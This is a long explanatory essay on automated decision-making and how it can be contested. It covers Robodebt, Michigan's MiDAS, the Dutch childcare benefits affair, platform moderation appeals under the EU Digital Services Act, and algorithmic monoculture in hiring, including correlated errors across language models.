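Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Compliance officers had previously spoken to recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under the scheme, recipients were sent an income figure and had to disprove it, or the department would raise a debt and possibly add the penalty, according to extracts from the inquiry's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A person whose old employer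 had closed might have had no way to get payslips.

The pilot began in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for that case only and did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court whose decision would have bound it in every case. Meanwhile, the department left the rule in place and kept sending demands to other people.

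The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. It had raised more than 400,000 debts, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. It later agreed to refund about A$750 million it had collected and cancel what people still owed.

In 2021 a class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, had launched the case, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. A royal commission later uncovered evidence that the court did not have when it approved the settlement. The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

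In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September, Parliament passed a law to protect these payments from tax and income tests. The money was due before the end of 2026, more than eleven years after the pilot began.

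### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, rather than just of owing money as in Australia. It began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), built by private contractors, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter could then appear to have been earning while claiming benefits, which is the same mistake as in Mia's case.

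MiDAS sent these claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work, and the software could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Someone who had received US$1,000 could owe US$5,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

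By August 2015, MiDAS had issued about 40,000 fraud findings with no employee involved. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 93%. This figure is much closer to a true error rate than the reversal rates in Medicare Advantage, which cover only people who appealed.

Federal officials raised concerns, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped letting the software find fraud by itself, and it settled the lawsuit in 2017 by promising to review past cases. It refunded about US$21 million. The refunds did not compensate people for other harm the accusations had caused, such as bankruptcy for some, and the state fought a separate claim for damages until Michigan's supreme court allowed it in 2022. The state then agreed, nine years after MiDAS started, to pay US$20 million to be shared by about 3,000 people.

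### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents receive a state allowance towards childcare and pay the rest themselves. Officials used software to select many of the people they investigated. Under the harshest rule, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. That rule came from the law and the way officials and judges interpreted it, rather than from the software.

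Suppose, hypothetically, that childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers €10,000. A mother can prove she paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She would repay about €417 if the allowance were reclaimed in proportion to the missing payment, but the all-or-nothing rule required her to repay the full €10,000.

From 2013 the tax authority also used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but did not learn why their scores were high. The parents had to produce the paperwork, often without knowing which document was missing.

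These parents could go to an independent court, but for years this did not help them. The allowance dated from 2005, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had kept pressing the issue, and the national ombudsman had criticised the tax authority in 2017. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

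The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. Better software would have spared some of them an investigation, particularly those the original software picked out partly because of their nationality, but it would not have reduced the €10,000 demand.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas corrected its formula sooner, because a court enforced the kind of procedure Citron had said was missing. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid needed. The state then began using software to sort people into groups based on their answers to a long assessment, with a fixed number of hours for each group. Some people's care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though their condition had not improved.

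Legal aid lawyers sued and learned that the software, which an outside company had programmed, mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting the rule. The lawyers did not have to prove that the formula was irrational, as the plaintiffs in Idaho had. Arkansas could still adopt another formula if it first published it for comment, and it did so.

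### Whether an automated decision can be legitimate

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that even accurate systems pose a problem. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to collect data and make or guide decisions. His argument has three steps:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand its reasons.
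2. Reliance on algorithms reduces the opportunities for both.
3. It therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when it improves their results.

Danaher's argument adapts an objection to rule by experts. Even if some people reliably know best, others may reasonably refuse to obey them unless given reasons they can assess. He separates the complaint that governments hide what they do with data from the deeper one that some systems are too complex for people to follow. Disclosure can solve only the first problem. Danaher considers human review and tools that help people understand algorithms, but doubts that either will be enough as systems become more complex.

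The legal scholar Cary Coglianese replies, in effect, that the law has never required so much understanding. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, only show that it measures temperature accurately. Similarly, an agency could describe the type of algorithm it uses and the goal it set, then show by testing that the results are at least as good as those of the old process. US courts already defer to agencies on complex technical questions.

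On this view, a responsible automated state would fulfil the aims of administrative law. Much of that law exists to control officials who might be biased, lazy or corrupt, and software has no interests of its own. An agency also has to state its goal precisely to program the software, which may push lawmakers to be clearer too. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the 15 busiest judges in one US disability benefits office. The share of claims they granted ranged from less than 10% to more than 90%, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge got the file.

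Coglianese's standard would have stopped Robodebt, because comparing the averaged figures with real payslips in a few hundred cases would have exposed the fault within weeks. Supporters of automation can therefore fairly blame these scandals on irresponsible automation. But for years nobody with power over Robodebt made the department run that test.

The cases also suggest that Danaher puts too much weight on complexity. Dividing by 26 is easy to understand, and thousands of Australians explained to the department why it was wrong, but they had no effective part in the decision. Danaher's worry about opacity fits the Dutch risk model better, since even the officials who used it did not know why a score was high.

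Another argument for coded rules is that they are easier to audit. Citron could count Colorado's 900 incorrect rules because notes on each software update recorded the corrections. Nobody could make such a list of the private rules that Dutch grant officials once followed. But the advantage depends on keeping records. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) points out that many benefits systems had no audit trail, which made it hard for people to challenge decisions or learn the reasons for them.

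Coglianese thinks an automated state could still lack empathy. He wants courts to consider a right to human empathy, which would let people talk to an official who listens. Software would still make the decision if it decides better. Such a right might have comforted some people who received a Robodebt letter, but it would have helped Mia only if the official could also cancel the debt.

### Recent limits on automated government

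Some governments now limit automation according to how much judgement a decision needs. Ferrari Zumbini compares several countries' approaches in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), and uses a hospital waiting list to illustrate the underlying problem. To automate the list, officials have to decide in advance how to weigh age against the severity of an illness, a choice that doctors would otherwise make patient by patient.

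Germany allows fully automated decisions only where the law leaves the authority no discretion. In the United Kingdom, a public body that has a duty to consider individual circumstances may act unlawfully if it follows a rigid formula instead. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows AI to support an official's decision, but the official must remain free to depart from it and is solely responsible for the result. The German approach prevents some mistakes but also excludes tools that might improve discretionary decisions. The Italian approach depends on officials having the time and independence that many reviewers lack.

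Spain's government uses software called BOSCO to determine who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. In 2018 Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies, asked to see the source code. The government refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the supreme court ruled that Civio had a right to the code.

The ruling helps people challenge the rule itself, but applicants who have lost the discount still need a separate way to challenge the decision in their own case. The two kinds of challenge can support each other, because an organisation that finds a mistake in the code can tell thousands of households what to put in their complaints. A single household would be unlikely to spend seven years in court over an electricity discount.

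### Who held the four powers

| | Set the rule | Applied it | Reviewed the results | Changed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and two departments | Software, with less and less staff involvement | The department, then a tribunal that could correct single cases | The government, when it faced defeat in court |
| MiDAS | The state agency and its contractors | Software alone | The agency and appeal judges, if the claimant saw the notice in time | The agency, under federal pressure and a lawsuit |
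| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament and the tax authority | Officials, partly on files that a model selected | The courts, which upheld the rule until 2019 | The Council of State, then the government |
| Arkansas home care | The state agency, with an outside programmer | Software, using a nurse's assessment | Agency hearings, then a state court | The agency, after the court barred the formula |

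Outsiders had some power to review the results in every case, so authority was never completely concentrated. But the Australian tribunal could not make the department apply its reasoning to anyone else, and the Dutch court agreed with the rule. In Australia, it was even hard to trace afterwards who had set the rule. The Robodebt Royal Commission had so little direct evidence that it relied heavily on old emails and briefing papers to reconstruct what had happened.

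## When a platform writes the rules, applies them and hears the appeals

In each of the government scandals, some outside body could at least reverse an individual decision. When an online platform suspends users, they can often turn only to the platform itself. The company writes the terms of service, runs the software that enforces them and employs the staff who hear appeals, and it can rewrite the terms whenever it wants. It therefore holds all four powers over its users' posts and accounts.

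The law restricts these powers, for instance by requiring platforms to deal with illegal content, but platforms mostly enforce their own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU enforced their terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Bergmayer (2018), in *Even Under Kind Masters*, argues that dominant platforms should owe their users due process, as governments do. Platforms with so many users inevitably make mistakes, and they have little incentive to set up a procedure for fixing them when the people they wrong have no good alternative. Bergmayer wants an independent public body to identify the dominant platforms. Those platforms would have to explain their actions against a user and let the user argue before an impartial decision-maker, though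 removing spam would not require a full hearing. The proposal would take review out of the platforms' hands and require them to follow their own stated policies. It deliberately leaves open what those policies should contain, so platforms would still set the rules.

### How Uber's software cut off drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts without human involvement. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked drivers' behaviour and their ratings from passengers. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, the AP found, sometimes shut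 them out permanently if their ratings stayed low.

According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the AP found no human involvement because a software flag was enough to close the account. Even if an employee looked at the case later, the driver had already stopped earning. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Losing an income is serious enough to bring a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, and a driver who does not know that software made a decision has no reason to ask for a person to review it. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

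The decision came six years after the complaint. A French human rights organisation complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers and added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the investigation. It first fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for not properly informing drivers, then €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. Uber had stopped the deactivations by the time the authority ruled on them.

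The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a separate claim for damages.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also says it ended the practices years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

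The factual dispute is therefore about permanent deactivations for low ratings. A brief suspension is no less automated, though its length affects how much harm it caused. A chance to object afterwards also doesn't solve the problem George Eldridge had with his disability benefits, because the income stops before anyone hears the other side.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total. The fine is based on Uber's size and equals about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

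Even if the fine is upheld on appeal, Uber will keep most of its authority over drivers. The GDPR does not forbid companies from rating drivers or deactivating those with low ratings. Uber can still set and change the minimum rating. The AP's decision requires a person to check whether a driver has fallen below it, but Uber can employ that person, and drivers still appeal to Uber.

### Reasons, a complaint and an outside review

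The EU has tried to give users of social media and online shops a reviewer who does not work for the platform. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, sets out three stages.

Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user which rule it applied and why. The platform must also say whether it used automation and explain how to challenge the decision.

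Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform itself, free of charge. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint, but it may not rely on software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays nothing or a small fee. The body's decision is not binding, but the platform has to engage in good faith, and users can still go to court. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that nine such bodies were operating by June 2026.

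If these articles worked as intended, they would help at most of the points where a challenge can fail. The user would learn of the decision and the grounds for it, know where to complain, and eventually reach an independent reviewer. The main omission is that this reviewer cannot order the platform to do anything.

### What 165 million complaints show

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Companies can evidently reverse their own decisions often, and these almost 50 million reversals are far more than any court or tribunal could have made.

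Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result. That average is a poor guide to any one company because the rates varied so much. TikTok reversed its decisions in 46% of complaints, YouTube in 10% and the shopping site SHEIN in 94%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

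As with insurance denials, these reversal rates are not error rates, and they also depend on how easy each platform makes it to complain. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts, and 100 of the removals at each are wrong:

| | Complaints | Wrong removals among them | Reversal rate | Wrong removals never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A, with a one-click complaint form | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 10 |
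| Platform B, with a form that is hard to find | 50 | 40 | 80% | 60 |

If both platforms decide every complaint correctly, B has a much higher reversal rate than A, although it made the same number of mistakes and corrected fewer than half as many. YouTube's low rate could mean that it removes posts more carefully than TikTok does, receives weaker complaints, or has reviewers who are reluctant to overrule their colleagues. Maynard's totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

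Platforms also have some control over who may complain. Under Article 23 of the DSA, they can suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. The largest platforms imposed 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for more than 1.5 million of them. Some limit is necessary, since automated complaints could bury the genuine ones, but each platform judges for itself whether the complaints against it are unfounded.

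Very few disputes go further. People took 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in those six months, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Some users accept the platform's answer, and others never learn that an outside body exists. One of the bodies complained that they are "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

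In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content. According to the American Society of International Law's summary of the findings, their reporting forms required several steps and appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that may confuse or discourage users.

### Appeals Centre Europe and the missing posts

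The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified bodies and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. A user fills in a form, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed post. The centre's staff then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions those policies make for human rights. If the platform does not send the post within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

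Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of these decisions, it ruled by default because the platform had not supplied the content. It was able to review the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

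The content was missing most often in disputes over suspended accounts, where the user may have the most to lose:

| Dispute | Decisions | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned, where the centre saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | about 5,200 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed a post | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a reported post | more than 3,200 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

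The number of decisions on suspensions is the total minus the other two rows. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspensions.

A default is a win for the user on paper, but nobody has decided whether the user was right. If the default decisions count as wins, users won 88% of the centre's cases. For a better estimate, apply the rates in the last column to the roughly 5,100 defaults on suspensions, 1,200 on removed posts and 1,100 on posts left up:

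(1,714 + 0.35 × 5,100 + 0.52 × 1,200 + 0.63 × 1,100) ÷ 10,285 ≈ 47%

The 1,714 cases are those the centre overturned after seeing the content. This estimate assumes that the missing posts resemble the ones the platforms supplied, and they may not. If platforms find it easiest to produce a post when the violation was obvious, 35% would be too low for suspensions.

In Maynard's totals, out-of-court bodies decided against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they ruled on, more than twice the rate for internal complaints. Maynard suggests that the stronger cases may be the ones that get this far, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. If the totals include defaults, some of the difference comes from cases in which no outside reviewer saw the post.

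### What a non-binding decision can achieve

User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, tracks what platforms do after its decisions. In 64.9% of cases in its 2025 report, the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should. The rate was near 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta, according to Eder and colleagues.

These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and cases in which the platform gave way before any ruling, so they don't measure exactly how often platforms complied with rulings against them. User Rights separately measures how often users got what they asked for, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

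A non-binding decision can therefore help if the platform is willing to act on it. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of a nude photo in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the photographer and recommended showing the photo only to adults, and Meta restored it in March 2026. The prospect of a ruling can also be enough to change a platform's decision. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's argument to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms changed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of its completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another.

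If a platform refuses to comply with a decision, the reasoning in it may help the user decide whether to go to court. A default decision, issued when the platform withholds the post, is much less useful because it doesn't assess the post. In an ordinary lawsuit, a defendant who doesn't turn up can lose and have to pay. A platform that withholds the post also loses, but it is free to ignore the decision, and it avoids a written finding that it misapplied its own rules.

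Regulators can supply some of the missing pressure on platforms to carry out the decisions of out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. The DSA lists carrying out these decisions among the measures the largest platforms can take to reduce the risks they create for society. Platforms must also publish the share of decisions they carry out, which a regulator can compare with the bodies' own records.

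Repeated decisions can also show where moderation fails. Three civil society organisations in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought hate speech disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which could see the post in more than 1,000 of them. The centre ruled against the platforms in 68% of those disputes and passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks. It knew of only a handful of those posts on which platforms had followed its recommendation.

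Disputes of this kind affect the person who wrote the disputed post, who takes no part in them. If Instagram removes a post because the centre recommends it, the author has lost a dispute they may not have known about. They can then use Articles 17 and 20 to demand reasons and complain. Making the centre's decisions binding would help people who report abuse, but it would also let a body the author never chose order the post's removal, so the centre would need to hear both sides.

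### Who produces the evidence

Most of these figures come from organisations with an interest in them. Dispute bodies depend on a supply of disputes, and users can choose among them without paying, so a body known for siding with users could expect more cases and more fees from platforms. Three of the people who wrote the article on compliance work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, and the other two work for User Rights. The European Commission used the figure of 50 million reversals to promote its own law, and platforms report their own results.

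None of this proves that a figure is wrong. Appeals Centre Europe upheld 65% of the account suspensions it could examine, so it does not always side with users. Bias at User Rights would not easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, because User Rights judged both companies. But the gap could partly reflect differences in the kinds of dispute, or in how well each company's systems can find an old post.

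Meta does, however, make the route to outside review easier to find than other platforms do, which is partly why it faces so many disputes, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). TikTok told the dispute bodies in August 2025 that it expected to make its own route easier to find by the end of the year. It did not reply when they asked again in December.

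### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta had already created its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Its members are lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians who review decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Oversight Board (2024) describes its mission as improving how Meta treats people and communities.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which is meant to keep the company from cutting off the money when it dislikes a ruling. The trust also provided the start-up grant for Appeals Centre Europe. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

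| | Platform's internal complaints | Appeals Centre Europe | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The platform | Platforms, after a start-up grant | Meta, through a trust |
| Who chooses the cases | Users | Users, within the centre's scope | Mostly the Board |
| Effect on the case | The platform carries out its own decision | The platform may refuse | Meta has promised to comply |
| Effect on the rule | The platform may change it | None directly | Recommendations that Meta may reject |
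| Cases decided | 45.3 million in six months, across the largest platforms | About 10,300 in a year | A few dozen a year |

The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, so an ordinary user has almost no chance of a hearing. It is better suited to questions that affect many people. In September 2026, for example, it decided that Meta should have removed a deepfake video of a local politician in the UK because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The ruling binds Meta on that video, but it is mostly up to Meta whether to handle later deepfakes differently.

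Meta pays the Board, but the Board has still criticised the company. In June 2026 it said that one of Meta's bans raised "serious questions" about due process in its account deactivations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe had struggled with the same part of Meta's system. In October the Board's co-chairs criticised Meta over an Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, and over content about Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to Combs's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

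A glitch is plausible in a system this large, but outsiders can't test that explanation without Meta's records, and during an election a correction can come too late to help. The Board can criticise such failures publicly, which matters to a company that cares about its reputation. Meta still decides what rules to have and whether to accept the Board's advice on them, so it keeps two of the four powers and exercises a third whenever it applies a rule.

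### Privacy, scope and scale

Platforms sometimes have good reasons for not cooperating. YouTube told Courthouse News in 2025 that it would not hand over user data "without a data sharing agreement in place that respects user privacy". Privacy is a serious concern here because a suspended account can contain other people's messages and pictures, and the account holder cannot consent on their behalf. But because YouTube sent no content during Appeals Centre Europe's first ten months, the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. The two later signed an agreement, and YouTube began sending content. The privacy problem could therefore be solved, but users had no way to speed up the negotiations.

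The second objection is that the law does not cover many disputes. YouTube maintains that the DSA does not cover comments. Some platforms argue that Article 21 does not apply when they suspend an account for repeatedly sharing possible violations, but Appeals Centre Europe says this is incorrect. Users do bring cases that Article 21 does not cover. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those rejections were for this reason. Hungary's dispute body turned away people who had lost their accounts after being hacked because it could find no separate platform decision to review.

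In such cases a platform has made the account unusable without making a decision in the legal sense. The argument over scope is therefore partly about which uses of a platform's power anyone may review, and a platform that settles it by withholding the post is judging its own case. A regulator or court would be a better judge. As of spring 2026, platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the European Commission were negotiating recommendations on how the process should work.

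The hardest objection to outside review to answer is scale. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025. At half an hour each, outside review would take 13.8 million hours, or more than 15,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers would also disagree with one another, and nine bodies interpreting the same rule separately could treat identical posts differently. The consistency of a single rulebook and the ability to fix an error for everyone at once favour leaving review with the platform.

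Bergmayer replies that having a billion users is no excuse for denying them a way to correct mistakes, and that the largest companies can afford to provide one. This argument is strongest for suspended accounts, which are fewer than removed posts and can be someone's source of income. Independent review of every complaint about a minor post would cost more than most users would think it was worth.

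Measuring how well a platform decides complaints would cost much less. Reviewers could check a random sample of 2,000 rejected complaints, as auditors did with Medicare Advantage denials. If they applied the platform's rules correctly, the sample would give the error rate to within about two percentage points. At half an hour per complaint, the work would take one reviewer about seven months. The platform would have to supply all 2,000 posts, including those from suspended accounts.

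## When many organisations rely on the same model

A job applicant rejected by five employers may not know that one vendor's software produced all five rejections, whereas someone whose account a platform suspends at least knows which company did it. Authority over hiring is formally distributed, because each employer decides for itself and none can bind the others, but a vendor unknown to applicants may have set most of the criteria that all five employers use.

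When many organisations rely on the same model, the result is called an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) traces the term to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field holds the same plant. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) also applies it to systems that are only similar, for instance because different companies trained them on the same data. A monoculture can lead to what the paper calls outcome homogenisation, where the same people get the bad result from every decision-maker they deal with.

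Hedden and Raghavan (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who kept failing personality tests, eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. Such overlap is likely when a few vendors dominate the market. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the vendor HireVue was supplying algorithms in May 2023 to more than 60 of the 100 biggest US companies by revenue and to eight of the ten biggest federal agencies.

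### Five employers and one mistake

Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and that Maria, who is qualified, applies to all five. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If three of the employers use the same model, those three always agree, so Maria faces three separate decisions and the chance is 0.2³, or 0.008. If all five use it, she faces a single decision and the chance is 0.2.

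| Arrangement | Chance that all five reject Maria | Shut out, per 100,000 qualified applicants | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods | 0.00032 | 32 | 1 |
| Three employers share a model | 0.008 | 800 | 25 |
| All five share a model | 0.2 | 20,000 | 625 |

In every row, each employer's error rate is 20% and a qualified applicant receives one wrongful rejection on average. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would therefore see no difference between the three arrangements.

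The last column is the measure that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2022:

homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates

Independent decisions would produce a value of 1. A "failure" can be a mistake or simply a rejection, since in hiring people often disagree about who deserved the job. Dividing by the separate rates keeps a group of inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous because they all fail often. But the measure can be alarmingly high when few people are affected. If the five employers shared a model that wrongly rejected 1% of qualified applicants, homogenisation would be 100 million, although only 1% of qualified applicants would be shut out by all five. Reports of the measure should therefore include the number of people shut out.

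### What happens with systems in use

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test on commercial products. It used results from 2020 to 2022 for systems that recognise spoken commands, emotions in faces, or the sentiment of a text. Each task had three competing products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, the three products failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent. Joint failures exceeded the rate expected under independence on all eleven datasets.

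Improvements mostly helped people whom another product already served. When one product improved, cases that both competitors had got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix. In one year Amazon's text system corrected 303 mistakes on a Chinese dataset, and at least one competitor had already got each of those cases right.

Products would fail together to some extent simply because some cases are harder than others, but Toups and colleagues report that they had no trouble labelling the faces that every product got wrong. People share mistakes too. In a comparison of skin-condition diagnoses, dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than the models'. However, only the models' results coincided more often on darker skin than on lighter skin.

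The 2026 hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues covers real applicants rather than test datasets. The vendor pymetrics had people play short online games and recommended for or against them based on how they played. The researchers obtained its records for about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Employers had some influence on how the model judged applicants, mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees for it to treat as good examples. But most of the games were the same across employers, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

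Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers' own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also found more people with no recommendation than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation.

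This excess might reflect real differences between applicants, since someone poorly suited to one job may be poorly suited to similar ones. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality that could rule this out. They point to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, in which rejections by every company were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. I find that comparison weaker than it looks, because the invented applicants were equally appealing by design, which removed a major reason for employers to agree.

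The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people applying to a realistic range of positions would need to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

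Employers now also screen applicants with large language models from several companies, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

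In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. If the 20 rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but far less than unrelated rankings would have. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for that job.

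Kim and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence suggests that the training that makes models useful also makes them agree more often. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten openly available models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The models repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for the same vacancy. Before post-training, 5.6% of candidates were rejected by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%.

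Most of the increase came from agreement on factors other than race, sex and age. These probably included skills and job history, where employers would welcome agreement. But post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. Among older candidates, 20.1% were rejected by nearly every model, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The profiles were simplified and no employer used these results, so the percentages do not estimate rejection rates in the real job market.

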